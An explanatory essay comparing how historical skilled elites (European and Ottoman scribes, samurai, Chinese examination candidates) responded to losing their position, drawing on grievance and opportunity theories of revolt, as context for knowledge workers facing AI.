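# What Happened to Displaced Skilled Elites in History, and What It Suggests for Knowledge Workers

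## What a displaced skilled elite is and what decides its response

A skilled elite is a group whose rank, income or access to power rests on a skill or credential that is hard to acquire. Scribes, samurai and the scholar-officials of imperial China were all skilled elites, and all lost their position. Historians and social scientists study these losses to learn where the displaced people went and why a few took up arms while most found another way to live. The question now matters to programmers, lawyers, analysts and other knowledge workers because AI systems can do a growing part of their work.

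Displacement is the loss of that income, rank or access because nobody needs or honours the skill or credential any longer. It can affect incumbents, who already hold positions, such as a copyist with paying clients. It can also affect aspirants, who have invested in the skill or credential and expect a position they do not yet hold, such as a student who has spent ten years on the Chinese classics when the government cancels the examination.

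Displaced elites' responses range from accommodation to radicalization. Accommodation means accepting the change and seeking a place within the new order. Radicalization means turning to movements that reject the existing political order, whether by votes or by force. Incumbents with political influence may also try to delay the change. The same person can accommodate first and radicalize later, so these terms describe courses of action more than types of people.

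### The cases

- European scribes copied books by hand for churches, universities and private buyers. From the 1450s printers with movable type took over most of that work.
- Ottoman scribes lived from manuscripts and documents in Arabic script. Muslim printers in Istanbul began to print in that script only in the late 1720s, so the scribes' loss came very late.
- The samurai were Japan's hereditary warrior class, about 1.8 million people in 400,000 families according to *The Economic Rehabilitation of the Samurai in the Early Meiji Period* (2011). After the revolution of 1868, known as the Meiji Restoration, the new government ended their stipends and their privileges.
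- Chinese examination candidates spent years, often decades, preparing for the tests that led to government office. The imperial court abolished the examinations in 1905, and with them the candidates' route to office and rank.
- Telephone operators and office clerks ran the switchboards and paperwork of the twentieth century. Automatic exchanges and then computers took over many of their tasks, and with them jobs, openings for newcomers and some of the standing of office work.

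Clerks were lower middle class rather than an elite. They earned a salary for non-manual work but had little power, and a few months of training could produce a competent one. They belong in the comparison for two reasons. Much of their work was routine, meaning it followed explicit rules and could therefore be programmed, which makes them the nearest precedent for software taking over office tasks. They also show how much of the older pattern depends on being an elite. Samurai had weapons, comrades and often a former lord to rally around, but most knowledge workers today look more like payroll clerks, who had none of these.

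### How a skill loses its value

Sometimes a machine takes over the task. The loss then spreads from one workshop or office to the next, with no single date and no one obviously responsible, and no government can easily reverse it. Mechanization usually expands some other trade as it shrinks the old one, so displaced workers may have other work to move into.

A state can also abolish the privilege, as Japan's new rulers did. Every incumbent then loses it at about the same time and knows exactly who is responsible. But a government that ends a privilege has money and posts to fill, so it can buy people off or employ them. *Making reform and stability compatible with each other* (Yamada, 2021) describes how the Meiji government employed former samurai selectively. It moved those with money or administrative talent into the new ministries, schools, banks and businesses, and left large numbers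 of the rest to lose their income.

The remaining cause is difficulty getting into elite posts. The posts may still exist and even pay well, but they have closed to newcomers, or candidates outnumber them (the social scientist Peter Turchin calls the latter elite overproduction). Incumbents may be unaffected. The losers are aspirants, who tend to be young, as revolutionaries often are. Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024) note in *Revolutions and rational choice*, a review of fifty years of economic theory on revolt, that Robespierre was 31 and Danton 30 in 1789, and that the leaders of the Cuban Revolution were about the same age.

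Real cases mix these causes. In the Chinese reform of 1905, the state abolished a privilege, but the people hit hardest were those still trying to enter the elite. The samurai lost their stipends by decree, but a conscript army had also made a hereditary warrior class unnecessary. Separating the causes still helps, because each leaves different people aggrieved and gives them someone different to blame. Blame may strongly affect how a group responds. Passarelli and Tabellini's *Emotions and Political Unrest* (2017) models protest as an emotional reaction to unfair treatment. In the model, people accept lower welfare when they see that the government has little room to act. If that is right, a group displaced by a machine should be more resigned than one displaced by a decree, unless it believes the government could have stopped the machine and chose not to.

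### Two accounts of why people resist

One account starts from grievance. Its best-known statement is *Why Men Rebel* (1970), by the American political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, and its central idea is relative deprivation. *Why Men Rebel Redux* (Gurr, 2011) repeats the original definition, a perceived gap between people's "value expectations", meaning what they feel they have a right to, and their "value capabilities", meaning what they believe they could get and keep.

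The definition suits fallen elites because both halves of it concern perception. A former official living on a schoolmaster's pay may be far better off than the farmers around him and still feel robbed, because he measures himself against the post he trained for. The gap can open in three ways. Expectations may stay the same while capabilities fall, as when an incumbent loses his place. Expectations may rise while capabilities stay the same, as when a country produces more graduates without adding graduate jobs. Or both may rise together for years until capabilities suddenly drop. According to the encyclopedia article *Relative Deprivation*, researchers keep finding that groups whose conditions are improving launch most revolts. That fits ambitious aspirants better than incumbents in slow decline.

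Relative deprivation explains too much. Sociologists first used the idea in 1949 to account for puzzling patterns of satisfaction among American soldiers, and Walker and Smith, in *Fifty Years of Relative Deprivation Research*, remark on how seductive it is as an explanation after the fact. Somebody can always find a disappointed expectation behind a revolt, but the same disappointed expectations exist in many places where no one revolts.

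In the other account, grievance is too common to explain revolt, so the explanation must be something rarer, and the candidate is opportunity. The opportunity cost of revolt is what a person gives up by rebelling, such as wages, a pension, a career or a quiet life. People with little to give up are easier to recruit. Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, illustrate this with the Russian civil war, in which the Red and White armies together had four million desertions. The desertion rate was ten times higher in summer than in winter because the recruits were peasants, who had a harvest to bring in.

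Collier and Hoeffler compared five-year periods in which a civil war broke out with periods in which none did, across 161 countries between 1960 and 1999. Average income per head at the start of the war periods was about $1,650, compared with $4,200 for the others, and 30 percent of boys were in secondary school, compared with 44 percent. Income inequality was almost identical in the two groups. These results seem to favor opportunity over grievance as the explanation for civil war, but Collier and Hoeffler concede that low income can itself be a grievance, so the income figures fit either explanation. Their rebels were also mostly poor young men in poor countries, so applying the result to displaced elites relies more on the logic of the argument than on the data.

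The two accounts have moved closer together. *Why Men Rebel* treated political violence as a non-rational reaction to frustration, but Gurr now calls that a mistake because people calculate throughout the process. Economists who began by considering only gains and losses now also allow for feelings. Courtois and colleagues trace this change to 1974 work by the economist Morris Silver, which counted "psychic income" among the rebel's gains, including a sense of duty and a taste for adventure. Both accounts can therefore be combined in a single calculation.

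### A worked example

In an invented example, a displaced official used to earn 100. He can get a new job that pays 60, and the government offers compensation worth 25, so accommodation is worth 85 to him. If a revolt succeeds, he gets his old 100 back. If it fails, he loses the job and the compensation and suffers fines, prison or exile equivalent to a further loss of 20, which leaves him at minus 20.

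If the chance of success is *p*, revolt is worth 100*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 120*p* − 20. It beats accommodation, which is worth 85, only when *p* exceeds 105/120, or 87.5 percent. Hardly any revolt has odds that good. The threshold falls fast as parts of the settlement are taken away. If anger or honour makes rebelling worth 30 in itself, win or lose, each threshold falls by 30/120, or 25 percentage points, but not below zero.

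| What he has if he accommodates | Revolt pays if its chance of success exceeds | With anger or honour worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Job and compensation (85) | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Job alone (60) | 67% | 42% |
| Compensation alone (25) | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Neither (0) | 17% | 0% |

The bottom row is the dangerous one, because a person with no job, no compensation and a strong sense of injury will fight whatever the odds. Aspirants often fall in that row because they have no salary for a government to replace and no stipend for it to buy out.

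Compensation works here only because a failed rebel loses it. If the official has already sold his bonds and hidden the money, which would be harder to do with a salary, he keeps the 25 even if he rebels and fails. The threshold then goes back to the 67 percent set by the job alone.

Harsher punishment does little to deter people who are comfortable. Raising the penalty for failure from 20 to 50 moves the threshold for a man with a job and compensation only from 87.5 to 90 percent, but doubles it, from 17 to 33 percent, for a man with neither. Repression mainly deters people who have nothing else to lose, and a decent job deters a man more than either penalty does.

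It also matters whether anger can be satisfied by taking part or only by winning. Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, separates expressive rewards, which a person gets from taking part, from instrumental ones, which arrive only if the government falls. The 30 in the table is an expressive reward. If honour were satisfied only by winning, the threshold for the man with a job and compensation would be 70 percent instead of 62.5.

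### Why organization matters to both

The calculation so far treats the displaced group as one person making one decision. In reality, each official decides for himself, and he knows that a successful revolt will restore the old order for everyone, including those who stayed home. Suppose his own participation doesn't affect the outcome. If the revolt wins, he gets 100 whether or not he fought. If it loses, he gets 85 if he stayed home and minus 20 if he fought. Staying home is therefore never worse for him, and every other official can reason the same way.

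This is the paradox of revolution, which the economists Mancur Olson and Gordon Tullock set out in the 1960s and 1970s. In the version that Courtois and colleagues present, the net gain from joining is *p*₂*V* − *E*(*C*), where *V* is the value of victory, *E*(*C*) is the expected cost of taking part, and *p*₂ is the probability that one extra rebel tips the balance. In any large movement *p*₂ is close to zero, so the net gain is negative. Yet large numbers of people do join revolutions.

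Anger closes part of the gap. With the 30 added, the official who has a job and compensation will join if he thinks the revolt has a better than 71 percent chance of succeeding without him, and the official with neither will join whatever the odds. Organization closes the rest of the gap in both accounts. It turns many private disappointments into a common claim against a common opponent, and it improves the odds by coordinating people. It can also offer what Olson called selective incentives, rewards that go only to those who take part.

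The best illustration is from Vietnam, where peasants in two central provinces, Nghệ An and Hà Tĩnh, rose against French rule during a famine in 1930 and 1931. Courtois and colleagues recount the political scientist Samuel Popkin's objection that famine doesn't explain the revolt, because a worse one had killed thirty thousand people in the same area around 1900 without widespread protest. By 1930 the area had more than three hundred Communists, some trained abroad, who could carry messages and coordinate villages. The comparison covers only two famines, and much else had changed in thirty years, but it is hard to argue that misery explains the difference.

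Popkin's answer raises a question that the philosopher Jon Elster pressed: who organized the organizers? The first members bear the risks before there is anything to share out. This is a serious difficulty for peasants, but it may be a smaller one for skilled elites, who often have an organization already. Guilds, regiments, academies and ministries were built for other purposes, but their members know and trust each other and can recognize a leader. Apolte reports Tullock's view that rulers should worry far more about small groups near the centre, which can solve the free-rider problem, than about a deprived public.

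Beliefs about other people's loyalty can then have a large effect quickly. In Apolte's model, each person's willingness to be disloyal depends on how many others he expects to be disloyal. Below a critical share, the movement shrinks to nothing. Above it, each new defector lowers the risk for the next, and the number grows until the government lacks the resources to stop it. So the *p* of the worked example depends partly on what people expect of each other, and a single defection by someone prominent can shift it. Yamada thinks the Meiji government understood this. It moved the samurai most able to lead into new posts outside the army and cut their old ties of patronage. The poorer samurai stayed angry but lacked the capacity to rebel effectively.

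None of this makes grievance irrelevant, though Apolte comes near to saying so. He finds no consistent link between how deprived a population is and how likely a public uprising is to bring down its government. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min, 2010) finds otherwise. Using data on ethnic groups around the world from 1946 to 2005, it finds armed conflict with the government more likely where a group is shut out of power, more likely still where it has lost power recently, and more likely where it has a greater capacity to mobilize. The findings differ partly because Apolte studies the fall of governments and Cederman, Wimmer and Min study the start of fighting. Ethnic groups are not skilled elites, but the samurai of the 1870s had also recently lost power and had the means to act. Gurr has come round to much the same position as the paper, agreeing with the sociologist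 Charles Tilly that how people are organized is the immediate source of political action.

### The selection problem

Famous cases can make revolt look more common than it was, because battles and trials are better recorded than ten thousand men quietly becoming schoolteachers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hundred groups lose their position over the centuries and ten of them revolt. Historians write about all ten revolts but only ten of the ninety quiet cases. A reader of those histories would conclude that displaced elites rebel half the time, when the true rate is one in ten.

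Scholars have made the same mistake with data. Minorities at Risk, which Gurr founded, was for years the standard dataset on ethnic politics. Cederman and colleagues object that it limits its sample to mobilized minorities, so groups with few grievances hardly appear. Their own data include all politically relevant groups, peaceful or not, and conflict looks much rarer. Armed conflict occurred in only 0.45 percent of the years in which a group was mobilized or faced discrimination. Collier and Hoeffler, who also counted peaceful periods, found that civil wars started in 78 of 1,167 five-year periods, or 6.7 percent.

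The same bias affects individual cases. The best-known samurai are the ones who rebelled, but there were 400,000 samurai families. The two studies may also miss milder forms of radicalization, because they count only organized fighting with a minimum number of deaths (25 a year in one and 1,000 in the other). A displaced group that spent twenty years voting for parties hostile to the political order would count as peaceful.

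## Moving into the new trade: European scribes after printing

In fifteenth-century Europe, printing took over most of the scribes' book copying within about twenty years, and historians know of no uprising in response. The usual explanation is absorption, meaning that displaced people find work in the trades that the change creates or enlarges. A few well-documented careers support this explanation, but for most scribes it is an inference, because hardly anyone recorded what ordinary copyists did next.

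### Who copied books around 1450

Monks and friars copied books for their own libraries and as a religious discipline. Their orders fed and housed them, so they would still have a living if the copying ended. Universities had their own copyists, and from the thirteenth century Bologna, Paris and Oxford also used the *pecia* system. Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing* explains that suppliers rented out a popular text one section at a time, so that several people could copy it at once.

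Commercial scribes copied for pay, in workshops or at home. Lay readers wanted prayer books, saints' lives and romances in their own languages. Ramsmussen argues in *The transition from manuscript to printed book* that monasteries could not meet this demand, which grew steadily from the twelfth century. Notaries also wrote for a living, but they produced contracts, wills and other legal records.

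Many copyists weren't professionals. In a 2009 essay quoted in History of Information's *From About 1440-1470 the Production of Manuscript Books Increased*, the historian of printing Paul Needham gives the example of a Latin–German dictionary that survives in about 250 fifteenth-century manuscripts. Many of its copyists noted that they were students, in towns such as Basel and Ulm. They were probably making a schoolbook for themselves.

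Printing replaced the hand copying of texts that many people already wanted, such as missals, grammars and law books. It made no sense to set type for a single deed or letter, but standard forms were worth printing. In 1454 and 1455, the first printers in Mainz produced large numbers of indulgences, certificates that remitted punishment for sins. Some scribes then copied the printed version when writing indulgences by hand, according to Needham's *Book Production on Paper and Vellum in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries* (2015).

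### How fast the copying stopped

Some scribes wrote the date at the end of a finished book, and an international project has been cataloguing these dated manuscripts for decades. Needham's 2009 essay, *Prints in the Early Printing Shops*, counts about 10,400 of them from the fifteenth century. Writers on this subject usually repeat its figures.

| Years | Dated manuscripts | Share of the 1466–70 peak |
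|---|---|---|
| 1426–30 | 361 | 35% |
| 1446–50 | 688 | 66% |
| 1466–70 | 1,035 | 100% |
| 1471–75 | 800 | 77% |
| 1476–80 | 531 | 51% |
| 1481–85 | 389 | 38% |
| 1486–90 | 309 | 30% |

Scribes' output nearly tripled over forty years, partly because paper had become cheaper, and was still growing more than ten years after Gutenberg printed his Bible in the mid-1450s. A young man who took up the trade in 1465 had good reason to think he had chosen well, but output then halved in a decade.

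The fall began just as printing spread. Needham estimates that printers had produced about 200 editions by the end of the 1460s (325 to 350 in his earlier essay) and about 2,500 more between 1470 and 1475. At 400 copies each, the size of one 1473 edition whose contract survives, those 2,500 editions would come to a million books. Scribes in the whole German Empire had been making 15,000 to 20,000 manuscripts a year, according to the Swiss National Museum's *Book Printing in Europe* (2017), which dates printed books overtaking manuscripts there to 1469.

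The counts show the trend in copying but not the total, because most scribes never dated their work. If dating went out of fashion, the counts would fall even if copying didn't. Needham thinks this unlikely, since dating would have had to drop sharply just as printing took off. His 2015 recount, with 11,458 manuscripts in three-year groups, shows the same pattern. It also continues to the end of the century, when the numbers level off at around 200 every three years, about the same as in the early 1420s.

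A bigger limitation is that the figures count books, not people or earnings. Some of the decline reflects students who were spared copying out their own dictionaries. The figures also exclude deeds, letters and accounts, so a scribe who moved from copying psalters to keeping a merchant's books disappears from the data.

Scribes seem to have lost cheap work first. In a smaller set of manuscripts that Needham sorts by material, the number on paper fell by 72 percent between 1466–70 and 1486–90, and the number on vellum, the more expensive animal skin, fell by 59 percent. By the last five years of the century, both had fallen by about three-quarters.

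### Where the copyists went

Peter Schöffer had the most successful career of the scribes known to have moved into printing. He had worked in Paris as a young scribe before coming to Mainz, where Gutenberg was printing his Bible with money from Johann Fust. Fust sued Gutenberg over the costs in 1455 and went into business with Schöffer instead. Cabinet's *Fust and Schoeffer in Mainz, 1457-1466* credits the pair with the first printed law book and the first printed texts with commentary around them. Schöffer's training as a scribe was useful because early type imitated handwriting. According to History of Information, he cut letters for a 1459 handbook on church services that were modelled on a rounder, less formal book hand than the one behind the first types. But type design could never employ many scribes, because a single set of letters could print book after book.

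Colard Mansion's career in Bruges began similarly but ended badly. Renaud Adam describes him as a copyist, translator, printer and businessman. From 1476 he printed books, mostly in French, that looked like the luxury manuscripts of the Burgundian court. He put his money into type, which Musea Brugge calls a high-risk venture for any printer of the time. In 1484 he disappeared from Bruges without paying his rent, according to *Haute Lecture* (2018), a blogger's account of an exhibition on him, and nothing is known of him after that. Zacharias Callierges, a scribe from Crete, also gave up copying to become a printer. His press failed, but he was able to return to copying.

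Printers of every background often failed. They had to pay for type, paper and wages before they sold a single copy, and a crisis in 1472–73 bankrupted many of them. According to Engelsberg Ideas, only 23 of the roughly 100 printing houses that worked in Venice up to 1490 were still active in the following decade. Printing created work, but a copyist without capital could enter the trade only as an employee, and operating a press or setting type took different skills from copying.

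Decorating printed books was closer to what scribes and their colleagues already did. Early printers often left gaps for coloured initials and pictures, and the Flemish broadcaster VRT NWS reports that the craftsmen who finished manuscripts often filled them in. Mansion left room for painted miniatures in one version of a book by Boccaccio. This work was available only where printers didn't do it themselves, and some already could. Most of the small capitals in Schöffer's 1459 handbook are printed in red, and a few were added by hand.

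Printers often hired scholars, rather than former scribes, to correct proofs. In a 1472 edition of Cicero's letters, the Milan printer Filippo da Lavagna assured buyers that a learned man had read and corrected every page before it went to press. A scribe with beautiful handwriting but poor Latin would not have qualified for this work. Giuliani's *Notizie sulla tipografia ligure sino a tutto il secolo XVI*, a nineteenth-century study of printing around Genoa, includes Lavagna's note in a catalogue.

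Dealers could adapt more easily than copyists because they already had customers and premises. Bartolomeo Lupoto of Genoa had sold only manuscripts, and History of Information's *Scribes in Genoa Attempt to Block Competition from Printers* describes how he began offering printed books with hand decoration.

Handwriting was still in demand. When the priest Clemente of Padua asked the city of Lucca in 1470 for money to set up a press, the city offered him two florins a month on condition that he also teach writing in public to anyone who wanted to learn. Two generations later, the papal scribe Ludovico degli Arrighi published a printed handwriting manual in Rome and later designed type.

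A few rich clients still wanted books written by hand. Between 1507 and 1511 the cleric Guichardus de Papia paid for a five-volume Bible commentary on vellum, copied from a printed edition because he thought paper would not last. His first scribe, Henri de Beaujardin, died before finishing the third volume, and another French scribe, Johannes Broquet, took over. Half a century after Gutenberg, an Italian patron could still find two professional scribes for a job this large, though it employed only one at a time.

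Legal and administrative writing was probably the largest outlet for displaced copyists, and printing created more of it. Staglieno's *Sui primordi dell'arte della stampa in Genova* uses ten documents from the 1470s to reconstruct the history of Genoa's first press. Most are notaries' acts recording partnerships, debts, guarantees and the sale of the equipment. Notaries had their own training and rules of admission, so a copyist without work could not simply join them. He could more easily keep accounts or write letters for a merchant or an official. How many copyists did so is unknown, although the case for absorption depends most on this step.

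### The scribes of Genoa ask for protection

The best evidence of what scribes thought is a petition that the consuls of Genoa's guild of book scribes sent to the duke of Milan's deputy governor and the city's council in May 1472. Giuliani prints the Latin text. The scribes wrote that foreigners had recently come to the city and were destroying the scribes' craft by printing books of every kind. They complained that they paid taxes while the printers paid none and would leave as soon as they had made their money, as they had done elsewhere.

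The scribes wanted to reserve a short list of titles for themselves in Genoa and three neighbouring districts, not to ban printing. The list covered breviaries, missals, books of hours, psalters, and the grammars and simple Latin authors that schoolboys used. They said these were few and of little value compared with the countless other books that printers could produce. That was a little disingenuous, because prayer books and schoolbooks were the books that sold steadily. The guild also wanted the right to seize forbidden copies from anyone who had them, to have the printers arrested, and to keep the fines and the books.

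Two of their arguments went beyond their own incomes. They said that nobody would learn to write well any more if printing took hold, and that the new art was in the hands of Germans, who carried money out of Italy. They threatened to give up the craft and perhaps leave Genoa if the city did nothing, in which case it would lose their shop rents, among other things. The text contains no hint of violence.

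The second half of the petition is about some guild members and priests who were selling grammars written on sheepskin so poor that the letters barely lasted two years. The consuls wanted to forbid this too and to have the power to search for such books. Established scribes were evidently under pressure from cheap handwritten books as well as cheap printed ones.

In a reply dated 11 May 1472, the authorities sent the matter to the officials who reviewed guild rules and told them to hear the parties and report back. The officials' decision is lost. Giuliani notes that an earlier scholar dated a similar petition to 1474. That date may be a misreading, or the petition may have been a second attempt after the first failed.

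Later writers turned the petition into a story that Genoa had banished its printers. Staglieno found in the notaries' archive that the printers had worked openly, protected by powerful men who stood higher in Genoa than the scribes petitioning against them. In February 1471 Lambert of Delft and Antonio Mathia of Antwerp had formed a company with three of the city's leading jurists, who put up the money in return for 7 books in every 100, later raised to 10. Within a year the jurists had advanced about 968 lire, and the printers were shipping books to Lombardy and Naples.

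That press failed anyway because its partners quarrelled. Lambert sold his share in June 1472. Antonio moved to Mondovì in Piedmont to escape the plague, fell out with his new partner and went to prison. By October 1474 the press, type and tools had changed hands again, for seven ducats.

### A friar, an abbot and a legend

In Venice the loudest opponent was Filippo de Strata, a Dominican friar on the island of Murano who copied sermons and commentaries. In a Latin address to the doge, Nicolò Marcello, written in 1473 or 1474, he asked for a ban on printing. He called the pen a virgin and the printing press a whore, and accused the printers of being drunken foreigners who wanted to put scribes out of work. He said they rushed out texts full of errors, so that people who could barely speak their own language thought themselves fit to teach Latin. He also complained that they sold Ovid's love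 poetry to the young and Italian Bibles to people who should have been listening to a priest.

History of Information suggests that de Strata may have opposed printing mainly because it undercut scribes' prices. But he lived in a convent, so his own livelihood was not at stake. Some of his complaints were fair, since respectable scholars also thought the new editions of the classics were full of mistakes. The doge did not ban printing, and Venetian presses went on to publish more than 4,000 editions by 1500. De Strata was still attacking them in verse about twenty years after his first address.

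Johannes Trithemius, abbot of Sponheim in the Rhineland, wrote *In Praise of Scribes* in 1492. The treatise is mainly about the proper work of monks, though it is often read as a protest against printing. Trithemius urged monks to keep copying, and to copy even printed books on to vellum, because a paper book would last two hundred years at best while vellum could last a thousand. He said nothing that would have kept a commercial scribe in business. His own conduct was also at odds with his advice. He had the treatise printed in Mainz in 1494, and one small Mainz press issued nineteen editions of his works and, Needham writes, was practically his house printer. He also had much of his abbey's copying done on paper. He was wrong about how long paper would last, since hundreds of paper copies of his tracts survive. Around 1503 he did employ a professional scribe to copy a set of his printed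 tracts on to vellum.

Giuliani repeats a story of fiercer resistance in Paris, where 6,000 copyists supposedly held printing back until 1470. This is almost certainly a legend. Paris's first press opened that year in the Sorbonne, at the invitation of two of the university's own scholars. The number is also implausible, since at five books a year each, 6,000 copyists would have produced 30,000 manuscripts annually, well above the total for the whole German Empire. In the same passage, Giuliani writes that England forbade printing in 1480, but William Caxton had by then been printing at Westminster for several years. A better-known tale, that the Paris copyists had Fust charged with witchcraft because his Bibles were suspiciously alike, probably owes much to the similarity between his name and Doctor Faust's.

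### Why the scribes did not revolt

In his 1997 article *Why were there no riots of the scribes?*, which looks mainly at Germany, the historian Uwe Neddermeyer estimated that hand copying fell by about 80 percent between 1460 and 1480, much more steeply than the dated manuscripts suggest. He argues that the fall caused no economic hardship because most scribes depended on a church, a monastery or a wealthy patron, which kept supporting them when the copying stopped. Many turned to more interesting work, for instance as librarians.

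The Church did not fight the printers, and soon became one of their best customers. According to History of Knowledge's *Learning from Early Printed Books* (2019), religious communities ran only about twenty presses of their own and ordered most of what they needed from lay printers. In 1481 an abbot ordered 500 copies of a missal from a printer in Bamberg. A uniform printed text suited the Church better than handwritten copies, each with its own mistakes. The archbishop of Mainz restricted printers in 1485, but he did so to control translations into German, not to protect copyists.

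Neddermeyer's argument is weaker for people who copied for money. The consuls in Genoa said that printing left them unable to support their families. They had an interest in saying so, but they also asked for powers of arrest, which guilds rarely do unless a rival is harming them.

Small numbers are a better explanation for this group. If a full-time copyist produced five books a year, which is only a guess, 3,000 to 4,000 copyists could have made every manuscript in the German Empire. Many of the actual copyists were monks and students, and the rest were scattered across many towns. Most towns would have had only a handful of commercial scribes, too few to form a crowd.

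Scribes were poorly organized to oppose printing. Those in Genoa had a guild whose consuls could draft a petition, but according to that petition, countless other citizens copied for a living outside the guild, in secret because they were poor. In Bruges the book trades shared a guild, and Mansion was a member, so any campaign against printers there would have targeted colleagues. The people best placed to lead a campaign, such as Mansion and Lupoto, also had the money and contacts to change trades, which deprived the scribes of likely leaders. The Meiji government later did the same to the samurai on purpose by giving the ablest of them new posts.

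Scribes could not expect much help from rulers either. In 1469 the Venetian government gave the printer Johannes of Speyer a five-year monopoly, and its councillors wrote that such an innovation "must be supported and nourished with all our goodwill and resources" (quoted in Primary Sources on Copyright). The bishop of Bamberg paid for an early printed Bible. Rulers who welcomed printers made resistance look hopeless, but they had not taken anything away from the scribes by decree, so there was no obvious official to blame. The Genoa petitioners blamed foreigners and asked the government for help. Muslim printers in Istanbul started almost three centuries later, which suggests that the attitude of rulers mattered a great deal.

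Growing demand for writing is the most popular explanation and the hardest to test. It fits the boom in manuscripts before 1470 and the rapid growth in printed books afterwards, both signs that more people were reading. It may well explain why no lasting grievance developed. But a copyist who lost his customers in 1475 needed work within months, and most of the evidence that such copyists found it comes from exceptional people. A scribe who became a printer could put his name in every book he produced, whereas one who gave up and went to work in his brother's shop left no trace. The selection problem is therefore reversed for scribes, because those who adapted successfully are easier to find.

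Commercial scribes who copied cheap books, like the school grammars and plain prayer books on the Genoa list, were the most likely to lose out. Those too old to learn another trade, or too poor to buy their way into one, would have suffered most. Little is known about them beyond the names and dates at the ends of manuscripts, and those who copied in secret had good reason not to sign their work.

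## Delaying the new technology: Ottoman scribes and print

Istanbul's first press opened in 1493, when Jewish refugees from Spain printed a code of religious law in Hebrew. Armenians opened a press there in 1567 and Greeks in 1627. But nobody in the city printed for Turkish readers until İbrahim Müteferrika, a Transylvanian convert to Islam, set up his press in 1727. At the time, Turks wrote their language in Arabic script, the script of the Qur'an.

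Historians have found that much of the evidence for the usual explanation of the delay is poor. According to that explanation, the sultans gave scribes, or the religious scholars close to them, the kind of protection that the scribes of Genoa had apparently sought without success. If this is right, an elite can stop a technology when the ruler depends on that elite. Economists have worked out why a ruler might agree to this.

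### Why a ruler would refuse a useful machine

In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that the prospect of losing income is rarely enough for a group to block a new machine. Only people who hold political power and expect the change to take it away have both the means and the motive. Groups without power cannot keep a machine out, and many that tried failed, including the Luddites, skilled English weavers whom mechanization put out of work. A group strong enough to keep a machine out could usually do better by letting it in and taxing the profits, so it has no reason to block the machine if it is sure of keeping its power.

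Their model has a monopolist who also governs and a rival with a better technology. If the monopolist blocks the rival, he pays a cost *C*, keeps his old profit Π and stays in power with probability *q*. If he lets the rival in, he loses the profit and stays in power with probability *s*, but while in power he can tax the rival for *R*. Power also brings him *T* in taxes from everyone else. He blocks the technology if

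(*q* − *s*)*T* + Π − *sR* > *C*.

In an invented example, *T* is 100, Π is 20, *R* is 30 and *C* is 5. If his power is safe either way, blocking saves him 20 in profit but costs him 30 in tax, so he lets the rival in. If the new technology has a one in five chance of bringing him down, and blocking it keeps him safe, the left side becomes 20 + 20 − 24 = 16, which is more than *C*, so he blocks it. With these numbers, he blocks it whenever the risk is above about 12 percent.

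Acemoglu and Robinson's evidence comes from nineteenth-century landowners, who stood to lose from industry because factories drew workers off the land and pushed up wages. Landowners in Russia and Austria-Hungary feared revolution and resisted, while those in Britain and Germany expected to keep political control and did not. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of railway and Germany 5,856, but the Russian Empire had only 501 and the Habsburg Empire 1,357. Four countries are too few to settle the matter, and Acemoglu and Robinson call their own reasons for the difference speculative. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002) they add that a threat from abroad can make elites less willing to block change, as when Russia's rulers changed their policy after losing the Crimean War.

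Ottoman scribes stood to lose income from printing, but they did not govern. By this argument, they could not have kept the press out unless someone in power also stood to lose from it.

### What the sultan stood to gain and lose

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, think that person was the sultan. He lived on a share of what his subjects produced, and he could collect more when they accepted his right to rule. The ulema, the religious scholars who served as teachers, judges and legal advisers, did much to secure that acceptance. Preachers gave the Friday sermon in the sultan's name. In the sixteenth century the chief jurist Ebu's-su'ud ruled that the tithe could lawfully be as much as half of the crop rather than a tenth.

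The scholars' authority depended on teaching in person. A student read a text aloud to his teacher and earned the right to pass it on only after showing that he understood it. Printed books would have let people learn without a teacher, and the scholars' support would then have been worth less to the sultan.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sultan's subjects produce 100 and he collects 20 percent. Unrestricted printing raises output to 105 but weakens the scholars so much that he can collect only 18 percent, so his revenue falls from 20 to 18.9 even though the country is richer. If he allows only printing that doesn't weaken the scholars, output might rise to 102 while his share stays at 20 percent, which gives him 20.4.

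In the model, θ measures how productively people may use the technology, from 1 (no use) to a maximum of θ*. Output is *S*₀θ, the ruler's share is β₀*e*^(γθ), and his revenue is one multiplied by the other. The number γ is negative if the technology undermines his legitimacy. His best policy depends on how negative it is:

| Effect on legitimacy | Ruler's best policy |
|---|---|
| γ above −1/θ* | Allow every use |
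| γ between −1 and −1/θ* | Allow uses up to θ = −1/γ and forbid the rest |
| γ below −1 | Ban the technology |

Restrictions also cost money to enforce, which usually makes them less attractive, but a ban on one script was cheap to enforce because an official could recognize Arabic letters without reading the book.

European rulers censored particular books but, unlike the Ottoman sultans, had little reason to keep out the press itself. According to Coşgel and colleagues, the Church had lost much of its power to legitimize kings by the late thirteenth century, and the new universities had ended its hold on book production. Europe also had more to gain from printing, because between 10 and 30 percent of western Europeans could read in the sixteenth century, compared with perhaps 2 or 3 percent of Ottoman subjects as late as 1800. If one European ruler expelled a printer, the printer could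 also move to another state.

Coşgel and colleagues use firearms to answer the objection that the Ottomans disliked novelty. The Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, began using guns within decades of the Ottomans' first encounter with them, and most carried them by the mid-sixteenth century. Guns strengthened the sultan's hold on his subjects as well as his army. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of legitimacy, because the sultan also needed guns, unlike presses, to avoid losing wars.

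To explain within the model why the sultan changed course in the 1720s, Coşgel and colleagues argue that the scholars had become less useful to him. A few families had taken over the top religious posts. Half of the 58 chief jurists appointed between 1708 and 1839 came from eleven families. Corruption had also damaged the scholars' reputation, and the government relied more on provincial notables. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on inferring the sultans' motives from what they allowed. Nobody has measured γ for the Ottoman Empire.

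### The missing ban

Many histories report that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in Arabic script in 1485, on pain of death, and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Coşgel and colleagues concede that nobody has authenticated the edict. A writer mentioned it in a Turkish historical journal in 1911, and another replied in the same journal five years later that the Ottoman archives held no edicts from before 1553. In *The Beginnings of Printing in the Ottoman Capital* (2015), Pektaş also reports not finding the documents.

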